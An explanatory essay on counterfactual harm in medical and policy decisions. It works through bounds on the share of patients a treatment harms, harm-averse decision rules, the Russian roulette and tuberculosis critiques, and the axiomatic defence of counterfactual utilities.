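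Koch and Imai illustrate this with two populations. In one, half of patients would survive either way and the other half would die either way. In the other, treatment saves half of patients and kills the other half. Survival is 50% with or without treatment in both populations, so anyone with an identifiable utility has to give both the same recommendation. A doctor who wants to avoid harm would not object to giving a free and painless treatment in the first population, but would refuse to give it in the second.

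The condition is otherwise not very restrictive. With two actions and two outcomes, a counterfactual utility consists of eight numbers, one for each action and each of the four kinds of patient. A factual utility leaves only four of these free, whereas an additive one leaves seven, because it has to satisfy just one equation. In its simplest form, the equation requires the stakes to be the same for a patient whom the treatment would save and a patient whom it would kill. "First, do no harm" violates this requirement if it is read as a claim that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

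*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a person with additive preferences. Such a person may care a great deal about what would have happened under other actions, but doesn't care how the outcomes of different actions are combined within each individual, which is what harm depends on.

### With two actions, additive utilities add nothing

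Suppose a doctor feels regret whenever the option they rejected would have worked. They score a decision 1 if the patient survives and subtract 0.5 if the patient would have survived under the other option. This utility is additive, so the survival rates from a trial are enough to calculate its average. If 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated, treatment scores 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and no treatment scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, a difference of 0.45.

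A doctor who felt no regret but scored 1.5 for each survivor would get 1.2 for treatment and 0.75 for no treatment, so the difference would again be 0.45. The two doctors would make the same choice at any survival rates, even if treatment had a drawback. The regret only makes survival more important relative to that drawback.

Koch and Imai prove that this always happens with two actions. Each potential outcome belongs to one of the two actions. Suppose a term rewards not treating when the patient would have survived treatment. We can remove that term and instead subtract the same amount from treating when the patient survives. The difference between the actions is unchanged, and the new utility depends only on what actually happens. So when a doctor chooses between a drug and no drug, any preference we can apply using trial data can be applied equally well with a factual score.

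### With three actions, they can change the decision

With three actions, an unchosen option can affect the comparison between the other two. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrested person without supervision, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The outcome is whether the person commits a crime before trial, which detention always prevents. In a numerical version, 40% of people would commit no crime if released without supervision, and 45% if released under supervision.

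A crime counts as a loss of 1, supervision as a loss of 0.03 and detention as a loss of 0.3. If the judge counts only these losses, release has an expected loss of 0.6, supervision 0.58 and detention 0.3, so the judge detains everyone.

Suppose the judge also regrets being needlessly harsh. Detention adds *r* to the loss for each milder option that would have led to no crime. Supervision adds *r*/10 if the person would have committed no crime when released without supervision. Each of these terms involves one potential outcome, so the utility is additive. The expected losses are 0.6 for release, 0.58 + 0.04*r* for supervision and 0.3 + 0.85*r* for detention.

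| Regret *r* | Release | Supervise | Detain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.300 | Detain |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.470 | Detain |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervise |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.810 | Release |

These choices alone don't show that the judge needs a counterfactual utility, because a higher fixed loss for detention could also lead to supervision or release. The two approaches differ when the population changes. Keep *r* at 0.4, and suppose that 20% of people, instead of 40%, would commit no crime if released. The crime rates under supervision and detention stay the same. Supervision now has an expected loss of 0.588 and detention 0.56, so the judge switches from supervision to detention.

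No factual score could produce this switch. A factual score for each option, supervision or detention, depends only on what happens under that option. The outcomes under both options are unchanged, so the score would have to rank the two as before. The judge's switch is easy to understand, because detention is less regrettable when fewer of the people detained could safely have gone home.

A trial can measure needless detention, even though it looks like a counterfactual harm, because detention has a certain result, which leaves only one uncertain outcome for each milder option. Koch and Imai also consider harm to the public, which occurs if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. This harm depends on two uncertain outcomes for the same person through the product (1 − y₀) × y₁, so it fails the test.

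Additive utilities don't get around Theorem 4 either. They can depend on the survival rates for drugs that the doctor didn't choose, but R, S and no treatment each have the same survival rate in world 1 as in world 2. An additive utility therefore ranks R and S the same way in both worlds.

An assumption about people can sometimes replace the missing data. Koch and Imai show that every counterfactual utility becomes additive if the outcome is either good or bad and a stricter option never turns a good outcome into a bad one. Anyone who would commit no crime if released would then also commit none under supervision, so y₀y₁ equals y₀. The share of people whose crimes supervision would prevent is then the difference between the two crime rates, 45% − 40% = 5%. However, the assumption is false in Koch and Imai's numerical example. Supervision would prevent crimes by 25% of people and lead another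 20% to commit crimes they would not commit if released, so the judge's estimate of 5% would be a fifth of the true figure.

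## What a drug trial can reveal about how many patients were harmed

Researchers can use a trial's results to calculate the smallest and largest numbers of patients the drug could have harmed, without assuming, as the judge did, that an action never makes anyone's outcome worse. For survival, this takes only simple arithmetic, and the range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful.

### Between 0 and 20%

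Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, as for treatments 1 and 2. Only 20% of patients die with treatment, so the treatment harms at most 20%. It may harm nobody, because the 50% who would survive untreated could all be among the 80% who would survive with treatment.

In general, if p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ is the rate with it,

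max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ share harmed ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

These limits are called the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and every value between them is possible. For treatment 2, the share of patients harmed depends on how common the allergy is among robust patients. The share saved is always 30 percentage points higher than the share harmed, so it lies between 30% and 50%.

However large the trial, the gap between the upper and lower limits on the share of patients harmed equals the smallest of four numbers: the survival rate and the death rate under each option. For example, if 99% of patients survive on a drug, the range is at most one percentage point wide. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that trial data determine the exact share harmed only if, in every group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two options leads to the same outcome for everyone.

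The range of possible harm can be much wider when outcomes are scores instead of life or death. A companion paper, *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022), gives an example in which scores follow the same bell curve with and without treatment. The worst-affected 10% of people might lose nothing, or an average of 3.5 standard deviations. As with aripiprazole, the harm depends on the correlation between people's scores with treatment and their scores without it.

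### Characteristics that predict who survives

Patient characteristics recorded before treatment can narrow the range. Suppose the researchers tested everyone in the trial for a blood marker beforehand, and half of the patients had it.

| | Marker present | Marker absent | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survive untreated** | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| **Survive with treatment** | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| **Lowest possible harm** | 10% | 0% | 5% |
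| **Highest possible harm** | 15% | 5% | 10% |

We apply the formula to each half and average the results. The range for all patients shrinks from 0–20% to 5–10%, with no new assumption about how the treatment works. The treatment must have killed some patients with the marker, because fewer of them survived with treatment than without it. If doctors treat only patients without the marker, survival rises from 80% to 85%, and the treatment harms at most 2.5% of all patients.

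Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, prove that using patients' characteristics never widens the range. The range can stay the same even when the characteristics predict outcomes, contrary to their claim that this happens only if the characteristics carry no information about the outcomes. Suppose a different marker divides patients into two halves. Survival is 40% untreated and 75% treated in the first half, and 60% untreated and 85% treated in the second. The marker predicts survival, but the highest possible harm is 25% in the first half and 15% in the second, which still averages 20%, and the lowest is still 0.

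When patients' characteristics predict outcomes very well, the range of possible values for the share harmed can almost disappear. Kallus simulated a population in which the limits were 0 and 50% when the characteristics predicted nothing, and met at 25% as they became perfect predictors.

*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) extends such limits to several treatments and outcomes. Its example is an invented study of 900 people and a drug sold to prevent diabetes. The aim is to find how many people would stay healthy if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it. Each of these results is common by itself (63%, 55% and 56%), so up to 55.1% of people could fit the whole pattern. But within each of three groups defined by family history, one of the results occurs in only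 one person in 30, so at most 3.3% of people can fit the pattern.

Real characteristics are usually less informative. Kallus reanalysed a French trial in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private counselling, so a government might want to switch to it. The lowest possible harm from switching was zero when personal characteristics were ignored, but including them raised both that figure and the bottom of its confidence interval above zero. Some people who would have found work with private counselling would therefore not find it with public counselling. Kallus also found that moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling would harm some of them.

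The finding doesn't depend on a good model of who benefits. Researchers in a trial know each person's chance of receiving each treatment, so a poor model makes Kallus's limits looser but not wrong.

However, a lower limit above zero always comes from a group that does worse on average. In the marker example, the 5% is the 10-point fall in survival among patients with the marker, averaged over all patients. So when trial data prove that a treatment did harm, a factual measure applied to that group would also detect the harm. The harm that factual measures miss lies between the lower and upper limits.

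### Assuming how the two outcomes go together

Researchers can narrow the range further with assumptions about the joint distribution. The simplest, called monotonicity, is that the treatment never hurts anyone. The harm is then 0 and the treatment saves exactly 30% of patients. This assumption may be reasonable for a drug with no plausible way of killing patients, but using it to estimate harm is circular because it assumes there is none.

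Another assumption, rank preservation, is that treatment doesn't change the order of patients from most to least robust. The most robust 50% survive untreated and the most robust 80% survive with treatment, so the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. For survival, assuming rank preservation always gives the lowest rate of harm consistent with the trial's results.

The result also depends on which patients we line up. If patients with the marker form their own line, the first 95% survive untreated but only the first 85% survive with treatment. The treatment therefore harms 10% of them, or 5% of all patients. A researcher who assumed rank preservation before anyone discovered the marker would have reported no harm.

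A weaker assumption is that patients who would survive untreated are at least as likely as other patients to survive with treatment. At most 20% of these patients then die with treatment, and they make up half of all patients, so the treatment harms at most 10% of all patients. Treatment 2 harms exactly 10%, because allergy to it is equally common in robust patients and everyone else. The assumption would fail for a drug that caused a dangerous reaction mainly in people with strong immune systems.

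| Assumption added to the trial | Share harmed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0–20% | |
| **Treatment never hurts** | 0% | Any group whose survival falls |
| **Outcomes rise together across all patients** | 0% | Any group whose survival falls |
| **Outcomes rise together within each marker group** | 5% | Finer groups that raise the lower limit above 5% |
| **Those who would survive untreated do at least as well on treatment as others** | 0–10% | Groups that raise the lower limit above 10% |

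The marker rules out the two assumptions that imply 0% harm, but no trial can confirm any of the four assumptions. Even if survival rises in every group that researchers check, the treatment may still be killing some patients while saving more.

### Choosing a treatment for the worst case

A doctor who wants to avoid harm may know only its range. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some comparison policy. In the trial with survival rates of 50% and 80%, a doctor who gives harm an extra weight of λ gains 0.3 − λH by treating, where H is the share harmed and lies between 0 and 0.2. The decision depends on the comparison:

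- **Treating nobody.** The worst case for treatment is H = 0.2, which gives a gain of 0.3 − 0.2λ. The doctor treats if λ is below 1.5.
- **Treating everybody.** The worst case for withholding treatment is H = 0, which loses 0.3. The doctor treats however large λ is.
- **The best choice for the true value of H.** Treating could turn out to be worse by 0.2λ − 0.3, and not treating could turn out to be worse by 0.3. The doctor treats if λ is below 3.

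So two doctors with the same data and the same dislike of harm can make different decisions if they use different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the comparisons as alternatives, and the trial data don't determine which one to use.

They applied the method to the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had received a right heart catheter, a diagnostic tube that doctors pass into the artery leading to the lungs. This was not a trial, so they had to assume that doctors' decisions about who received a catheter were as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics. They estimated that the catheter raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

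Using the catheter on almost everyone could harm up to 30% of patients, while using it on almost no one could fail to save up to 25%. These maximums should differ by about 4.5 points, because harm minus benefit equals the rise in mortality. A rule that gave equal weight to causing a death and failing to prevent one had lower expected mortality than either extreme. But using the catheter under this rule could still harm up to 6% of patients, and more than 18% could die because it was withheld.

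Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a simpler rule based on each patient's predicted chance of surviving two months. With equal weights, the rule assigned the catheter to patients whose chance was below 50%, unless they had a do-not-resuscitate order. As the weight on harm grew, the cut-off fell, and in the comparison with never using the catheter, it eventually fell so low that no patient was assigned one. However, the 6% and 18% are only maximums, so a hospital that changed its practice because of them might be avoiding harm that would never have happened.

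Another method is to limit the worst-case harm and save as many patients as possible within that limit. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, show that the best policy is often to rank groups of patients by their average gain divided by their highest possible harm. In one example, the best treatment raises survival from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 points against 40, but up to 15% of its members could be harmed, compared with 5% in the second. The scores are therefore 3.3 and 8, and the second group comes first. If the limit on harm is strict, the first group may have to stay on its old treatment, in which case 85% of its members will die instead of 35%.

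Scauda and colleagues also reanalysed I-SPY2, a trial of several breast cancer treatments. They conclude that accounting for possible harm can change which treatments look least worth pursuing for particular patients.

### What patients choose for themselves

Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by also looking at what happens when patients choose their own treatment. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) describe a drug that makes no difference to the survival rate in a trial. It might affect nobody, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Outside the trial, where patients decide for themselves, everyone survives, whether or not they take the drug. If the drug affected nobody, letting patients choose could not have changed how many survived. So the drug must save some patients and kill others, and the patients must somehow have chosen correctly.

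Mueller and Pearl rely on limits that Tian and Pearl (2000) derived in *Probabilities of Causation*. In one of that paper's examples, Mr B has never used a certain drug and is thinking of starting. Only 0.2% of people who choose the drug die, but 1.6% of those given it in a randomized trial died. Half of people choose the drug, so for the average to reach 1.6%, the death rate among the other half would have to be 3.0% if they took it. Mr B belongs to that other half. Since he has also survived without the drug so far, his risk of dying if he starts could be as high as 3.1%.

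Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug with almost the same average effect in men and women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial: survive with the drug** | 49% | 48.9% |
| **Trial: survive without the drug** | 21% | 21% |
| **Free choice: take the drug** | 70% | 70% |
| **Free choice: survival among those who take it** | 70% | 27% |
| **Free choice: survival among those who avoid it** | 70% | 70% |

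The average treatment effect is 28 percentage points for men and 27.9 for women. The trial data alone are consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of either sex.

For men, the inference has three steps:

1. Men who take the drug by choice and survive are 70% of 70%, or 49% of all men. The trial shows that if every man took the drug, 49% would survive. The men who choose it already account for all of these survivors, so none of the men who avoid it would survive on it.
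2. Men who avoid the drug and survive are 70% of 30%, or 21% of all men. The trial shows that if no man took the drug, 21% would survive. So none of the men who choose it would survive without it.
3. The drug therefore saves the 49% who choose it and live, and would kill the 21% who avoid it and live. The other 30% die either way.

For women, the same steps lead to a different result:

1. Women who take the drug by choice and survive are 27% of 70%, or 18.9% of all women. If every woman took it, 48.9% would survive. The missing 30 points must come from the women who avoid the drug, who are exactly 30% of all women. So every one of them would survive on it.
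2. Women who avoid the drug and survive are 21% of all women, which is everyone who would survive if no woman took it. So none of the women who choose the drug would survive without it.
3. The drug harms nobody. Those who choose it would die without it, and those who avoid it would survive on it. It saves 18.9% of women among the first group and 9% among the second, for a total of 27.9%.

When men chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% survived, but only 49% would survive if they all took it. So at least 21% of men would live if left to choose but die if every man were given the drug.

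Here two kinds of factual data together determine what the trial alone can't. This is consistent with Kallus's theorem, because a patient's own choice is another characteristic that predicts outcomes. All the men who avoid the drug would die if they took it, and all the men who choose it would die without it, so in each group one option has the same outcome for everyone. The result is also consistent with the earlier proofs, which compare worlds that match in all the recorded data, because the data for men and women differ once their choices are recorded.

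Small errors in the trial wouldn't change the result much. If 52% of men survived on the drug instead of 49%, the harm would lie between 18% and 21%. A more serious problem is that the men in the two studies may not be comparable. In this example, every man whose survival depends on the drug makes the right choice without being told which it is. If real data looked like this, researchers would first need to check whether the men in the second study were healthier than those in the trial, in which case the drug might harm nobody. Scauda and colleagues call the exact figures a peculiarity of the example and say that researchers can rarely determine counterfactual harm so precisely.

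### Average outcomes for patients like this one

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn say they think doctors don't need to know what shares of patients a treatment benefits and harms. They think a doctor should compare how patients like the one being treated fare on average with each treatment, and choose the treatment with the better average. They object that even extensive data on other patients generally can't determine those shares exactly, which makes the shares poor criteria for choosing a treatment.

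Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud take a similar position and distinguish counterfactual harm from what they call interventionist harm. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) defines interventionist harm as lower average utility under a treatment than under the existing standard of care. A trial can measure this harm directly. By this definition, Mueller and Pearl's drug harms neither men nor women, since it raises survival by about 28 percentage points in both groups.

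This argument is strong when a doctor has to treat a man without knowing anything else about him. The patient has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. The doctor can't withhold the drug from the men it would kill without also withholding it from the men it would save, and it would save more than twice as many as it would kill.

Mueller and Pearl reply that men and women still face different risks, and that interventionist terms can't express the difference. A doctor who gives harm an extra weight above 1.33, so that killing one patient counts for more than saving 2.33, would treat women but not men, because the drug saves only 2.33 men for each man it kills. The difference also matters to someone who cares only about survival. A test that identified the men whom the drug would kill could raise male survival from 49% to 70%, but such a test could not help women,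 because the drug kills none of them. A research agency that saw only the two average effects would have no reason to fund the test for men first.

The American Journal of Epidemiology published an exchange between the two sides in 2025. According to Sawant and Stensrud, the notions of harm that Mueller and Pearl thought interventionists couldn't express have a clear interventionist formulation. Dividing patients by what they would choose shows how this can work:

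| | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men who would choose the drug** | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| **Men who would avoid it** | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| **Women who would choose the drug** | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| **Women who would avoid it** | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The drug does interventionist harm to men who would avoid it, since their average survival falls from 70% to zero. A doctor who compares average survival among similar patients, and includes men's own preferences in the comparison, will give the drug to all women and to the men who want it. This achieves the full 70% survival among men, and the doctor doesn't need to know the joint distribution or put any weight on harm.

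Patients' preferences also matter if the drug is scarce. Scauda and colleagues think it uncontroversial that, without further information, women should get the drug before men, because the average gains are the same and the drug harms no women. But if doctors can ask patients what they would choose, the men who want the drug should come first, because each dose given to them raises survival by 70 points, compared with 30 for women who would avoid it and 27 for women who would choose it. This assumes that patients make the same choices when a doctor asks as they did in the study.

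The rejoinder works here because the evidence of harm also identifies whom the drug would harm. With treatments 1 and 2, however, nobody can predict the allergy, so patients can't choose a treatment based on whether they have it. The two treatments may have the same average outcomes for every group that a doctor can recognise. Interventionist harm is then zero for both, although treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived. A preference for treatment 1 for this reason can't be expressed in terms of average outcomes.

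Dawid and Senn are right that this person could not tell from the survival rates which treatment to choose. Koch and colleagues point out that Dawid and Senn's objection about missing data doesn't apply to additive utilities, but harm-penalised utility isn't additive. Evidence from outside the trial results can still help. If pathologists find that every death on treatment 2 was an allergic reaction, and laboratory work shows that treatment 1 can't kill, then the harm is between 0 and 20% for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. A doctor who wants to avoid harm can choose treatment 1 without knowing the exact figure for treatment 2.

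## Russian roulette and tuberculosis: two cases against counting unrealised outcomes

Treatments 1 and 2 have equal survival rates, so choosing treatment 1 does not lead to more deaths. When the rates differ, a doctor who penalises harm may choose the option under which more people die. Critics of counterfactual harm have found one case in which hardly anyone would accept that choice, and another in which avoiding harm leads a hospital through a series of choices back to where it started.

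### Two guns

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) imagine someone who has to play the game once and can choose between two guns, each with one bullet. The default gun has six chambers and kills with probability 1/6. The other has seven and kills with probability 1/7. Anyone who wants to live will switch to the seven-chamber gun.

We need the joint distribution of the two spins to apply a harm-averse rule. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume the spins are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

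| | Would live with seven chambers | Would die with seven chambers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would live with six chambers** | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | 35/42 |
| **Would die with six chambers** | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 7/42 |
| **Total** | 36/42 | 6/42 | 1 |

Switching has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would otherwise have lived. Suppose causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, with scores of −1 and 0.5. The score for switching is then 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. Because this is negative, under this rule the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

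This rule is equivalent to harm-penalised utility with a weight of 1 on harm, which is close to the average answer in the vaccination experiments. Any weight above 0.2 leads to the same choice, because the benefit of switching is only 1.2 times the harm. When the two outcomes are independent, someone with weight λ switches only if switching divides the odds of death by more than 1 + λ. With a weight of 1, the player would switch from the six-chamber gun only to one with at least 12 chambers.

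The verdict also depends on how the two spins are related, which should make no difference to the player. Suppose the guns are replaced by a computer that draws a random number between 0 and 1, and kills the player if the number is below 1/6 under the first option or below 1/7 under the second. If the computer would use the same draw for either option, anyone who dies under the second would also have died under the first, so the harm of switching is zero and the rule recommends switching. If the computer would make a separate draw for each option, the harm is 5/42 and the rule forbids switching. Each option carries the same chance of death under both programs.

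Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to utilities that depend on outcomes that never occur. The standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, values an option only by the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Other preferences can depart from this theory too. Suppose one lottery pays $100 with probability 0.6. A second pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives you a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.2, so your overall chance of winning is also 0.6. If you count $100 as 1 and mark down every uncertain prospect by 10%, the first lottery is worth 0.54 to you and the second 0.531, because you mark down the ticket twice. Gelman and Mikhaeil don't think such preferences are always wrong, but want to test them on simple cases before anyone relies on them.

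### A chance of survival instead of a fixed outcome

The player could go back to maximising the chance of survival. Gelman and Mikhaeil think this solution is too easy because it abandons "first, do no harm", so they change the potential outcomes instead.

So far, each person has had one fixed outcome under each action, even if nobody knew what it was. Gelman and Mikhaeil suppose instead that each player has a probability of surviving with each gun, 5/6 with the first and 6/7 with the second. Switching then raises every player's chance of survival by 1/42. Since there is a gain and no loss, the score is 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84, which is positive, so the player switches.

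The two calculations differ in the order of their steps. The first compares the outcomes in each cell of the table, gives losses double weight, and then averages. The second averages first, to find each player's chance with each gun, and then compares the chances and gives losses double weight. If gains and losses had equal weight, the order would make no difference. (The paper has a sign error in its general formula for losses and once prints 1/6 for a survival chance of 5/6, but neither affects the result.)

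### Snakebites, Social Security numbers and headaches

The same numbers can describe fixed differences between people. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's medical version, a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote works for everyone except the one-sixth of people who have a genetic condition. A new one works for everyone except the one-seventh who have a different condition. The two conditions are independent. Doctors can give a patient only one antidote and don't know who has which condition.

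Out of every 42 patients, 7 die with the current antidote and 6 with the new one. Switching saves 6 patients but kills 5 who would have survived with the current one, so the rule again recommends no change. Here Gelman and Mikhaeil are willing to treat the outcomes as fixed and apply the asymmetric rule. They mention possible reasons to prefer the status quo even if more people die under it, such as the worry that social engineering takes away people's control over their own lives.

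A single patient whose genes nobody has tested seems to be in the same position as the player. He faces the same odds, a 1/6 chance of dying with one antidote and a 1/7 chance with the other, and would presumably ask for the new one.

But the cases do differ if a genetic test can show doctors which antidote would save a patient. Only the 1 patient in 42 with both conditions would then die, instead of the 6 in 42 who die with the new antidote. As with the allergy test for treatment 2, this reduction, 5/42, equals the harm of the switch. No test could do the same for the players, because nothing about them determines which gun will spare them. The figure of 5/42 is therefore useful for snakebite research but not for choosing a gun. This supports treating the two cases differently, though it doesn't justify refusing the new antidote to patients whose genes are unknown.

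Another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples is harder to classify. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it can choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed, but the two groups don't differ in any way that matters. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the outcomes as random, and conclude that the right description depends partly on why the decision-maker wants to avoid harm. If the test is whether anyone could use the information, this case is more like the snakebites, because a company that could look up the numbers would make the change only for customers whose numbers are divisible by 6, and would lose only those whose numbers are divisible by both 6 and 7.

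Most treatments probably involve both kinds of variation. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a headache treatment that never helps people with migraines and helps other patients with some probability. For example, suppose half of patients have migraines. The current drug relieves no migraine patients and 80% of the others, while a new drug relieves 30% of migraine patients and 70% of the others.

If a patient's outcome depends only on the type of headache and chance, the new drug adds 30 points for half of patients and takes away 10 points for the rest. Its benefit is 0.15 and its harm is 0.05. A doctor with a weight of 1 on harm switches to the new drug, because the benefit is more than twice the harm. If each patient's outcomes are instead fixed, and independent within each type, the benefit is 0.22 and the harm is 0.12. The same doctor then refuses to switch, because the benefit is less than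 twice the harm.

### Three options for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud argue against counterfactual harm using an example with more than two possible outcomes and invented rates. Patients with latent tuberculosis can go without treatment, take strong antibiotics that have side effects, or take weak ones that don't. Some infections survive the antibiotics and become resistant.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
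|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Death within a year** | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| **2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics** | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| **4. Latent tuberculosis** | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| **5. Cure with side effects** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **6. Cure without side effects** | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Sawant and Stensrud count a treatment as harming a patient if the patient does even slightly worse on it than on the current standard of care. A hospital adopts a new treatment if at least as many patients do better on it as do worse.

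The hospital starts with no treatment and tests strong antibiotics. The antibiotics harm patients who get outcome 2 when treated but would have had outcome 4 untreated. Half of all treated patients get outcome 2, but this half includes up to one-sixth of all patients who would have died untreated and so are better off. The antibiotics therefore harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients. The rest, between 1/2 and 2/3, are better off, and the hospital adopts the strong antibiotics.

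It then compares the weak antibiotics with the strong ones. A patient is worse off with the weak antibiotics if they lead to outcome 3 and the strong ones would have cured them. By the same reasoning, this applies to between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients, and the hospital switches again.

Finally, it compares the weak antibiotics with no treatment. The only patients better off on the weak antibiotics are those who would die untreated and those the antibiotics cure. Each group is one-sixth of patients, and the two may overlap, so together they make up between one-sixth and one-third. At least two-thirds of patients would be better off with no treatment, so the hospital returns to the option it started with.

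| Switch | Patients better off | Patients worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **From no treatment to strong antibiotics** | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| **From strong to weak antibiotics** | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| **From weak antibiotics to no treatment** | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

Knowing the joint distribution wouldn't necessarily help. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better under every option. (Their appendix has a misprint in the third group, corrected here.)

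| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/6** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **1/3** | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **1/3** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **1/6** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the three switches leaves exactly two-thirds of these patients better off. The example adapts work on dice that beat one another in a circle.

The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients gain or lose, but not how much. The first switch saves one-sixth of patients from death and the second spares one-sixth some nausea, yet the rule gives both the same weight. Sawant and Stensrud recognise this and also consider giving harm more weight than benefit. If being worse off counts more than twice as much as being better off, the hospital refuses the first two switches and never enters the cycle.

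### Measuring harm by its size

Richens and colleagues' measure accounts for how much each patient loses and compares every option with one default. We can test it on the tuberculosis example by using the outcome numbers from 1 to 6 as utilities and no treatment as the default.

The strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients, each of whom loses 2 points by dropping from outcome 4 to outcome 2. The average harm per patient is therefore between 2/3 and 1. The weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, each of whom loses 1 point by dropping from 4 to 3, so the average harm is between 2/3 and 5/6. Leaving patients untreated has a harm of 0.

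All three options have an average utility of 3.5, so giving no treatment has the highest harm-penalised utility for any positive weight on harm. The cycle doesn't affect this measure because each option gets a single score, and single scores can't form a cycle.

However, which option ranks first here depends on the choice of default. If strong antibiotics are the default, they have a harm of 0 and the same average utility as the other options, so they rank first. Weak antibiotics likewise rank first if they are the default. The default can also change in practice. A hospital that adopts strong antibiotics makes them its standard of care and will naturally compare the next drug with them.

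Even with a changing default, measuring harm by its size prevents cycles. A doctor who penalises harm switches only if the benefit exceeds the harm, so every switch raises average utility and no series of switches can return to its starting point. In the tuberculosis example, the options have equal average utility, so this doctor never switches.

When the default changes, the order of the offers matters. The roulette player with a weight of 1 would refuse to move from six chambers to nine, and a player who already had nine would refuse to move to 12. But the first player would accept a direct move from six to 12.

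Measuring the size of a harm also requires a judgement about how much worse one outcome is than another. Sawant and Stensrud prefer interventionist harm, which needs the same judgement because it ranks treatments by average utility. Two scales can rank the six outcomes in the same order but rank the treatments differently. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, with an average of 6.0 against 5.0 for weak ones and 4.2 for no treatment. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment is best, with an average of 6.7 against 5.8 for weak antibiotics and 5.0 for strong ones.

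### A longer list of outcomes

Koch and colleagues reply to both criticisms by going back to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. There are four, and they concern a person's preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
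- **Continuity.** If they prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.

A person satisfies these axioms exactly when their choices always maximise the average of some utility. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. The usual version of roulette has two outcomes, life and death. Koch and colleagues instead define an outcome as the choice made together with what would happen under each available action, which gives eight outcomes. For example, "took the seven-chamber gun and died, but would have lived with the other" and "took the seven-chamber gun and died, and would have died with the other" are separate outcomes.

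The old theorem, applied to this longer list, shows that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they maximise the average of a counterfactual utility. So the player who keeps the six-chamber gun can be consistent. To get back to standard utilities, Koch and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which people don't care what would have happened if they had acted differently. Critics of counterfactual harm can still defend that axiom, but they can't derive it from the other four.

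People also break the independence axiom in ordinary gambles if we list only what they win. In experiments Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is a one in four chance of playing the first, so the two majority choices conflict with the axiom. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret over missed winnings can produce both choices and still satisfy independence on the longer list. This makes counterfactual utilities more plausible as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't show whether doctors should use them.

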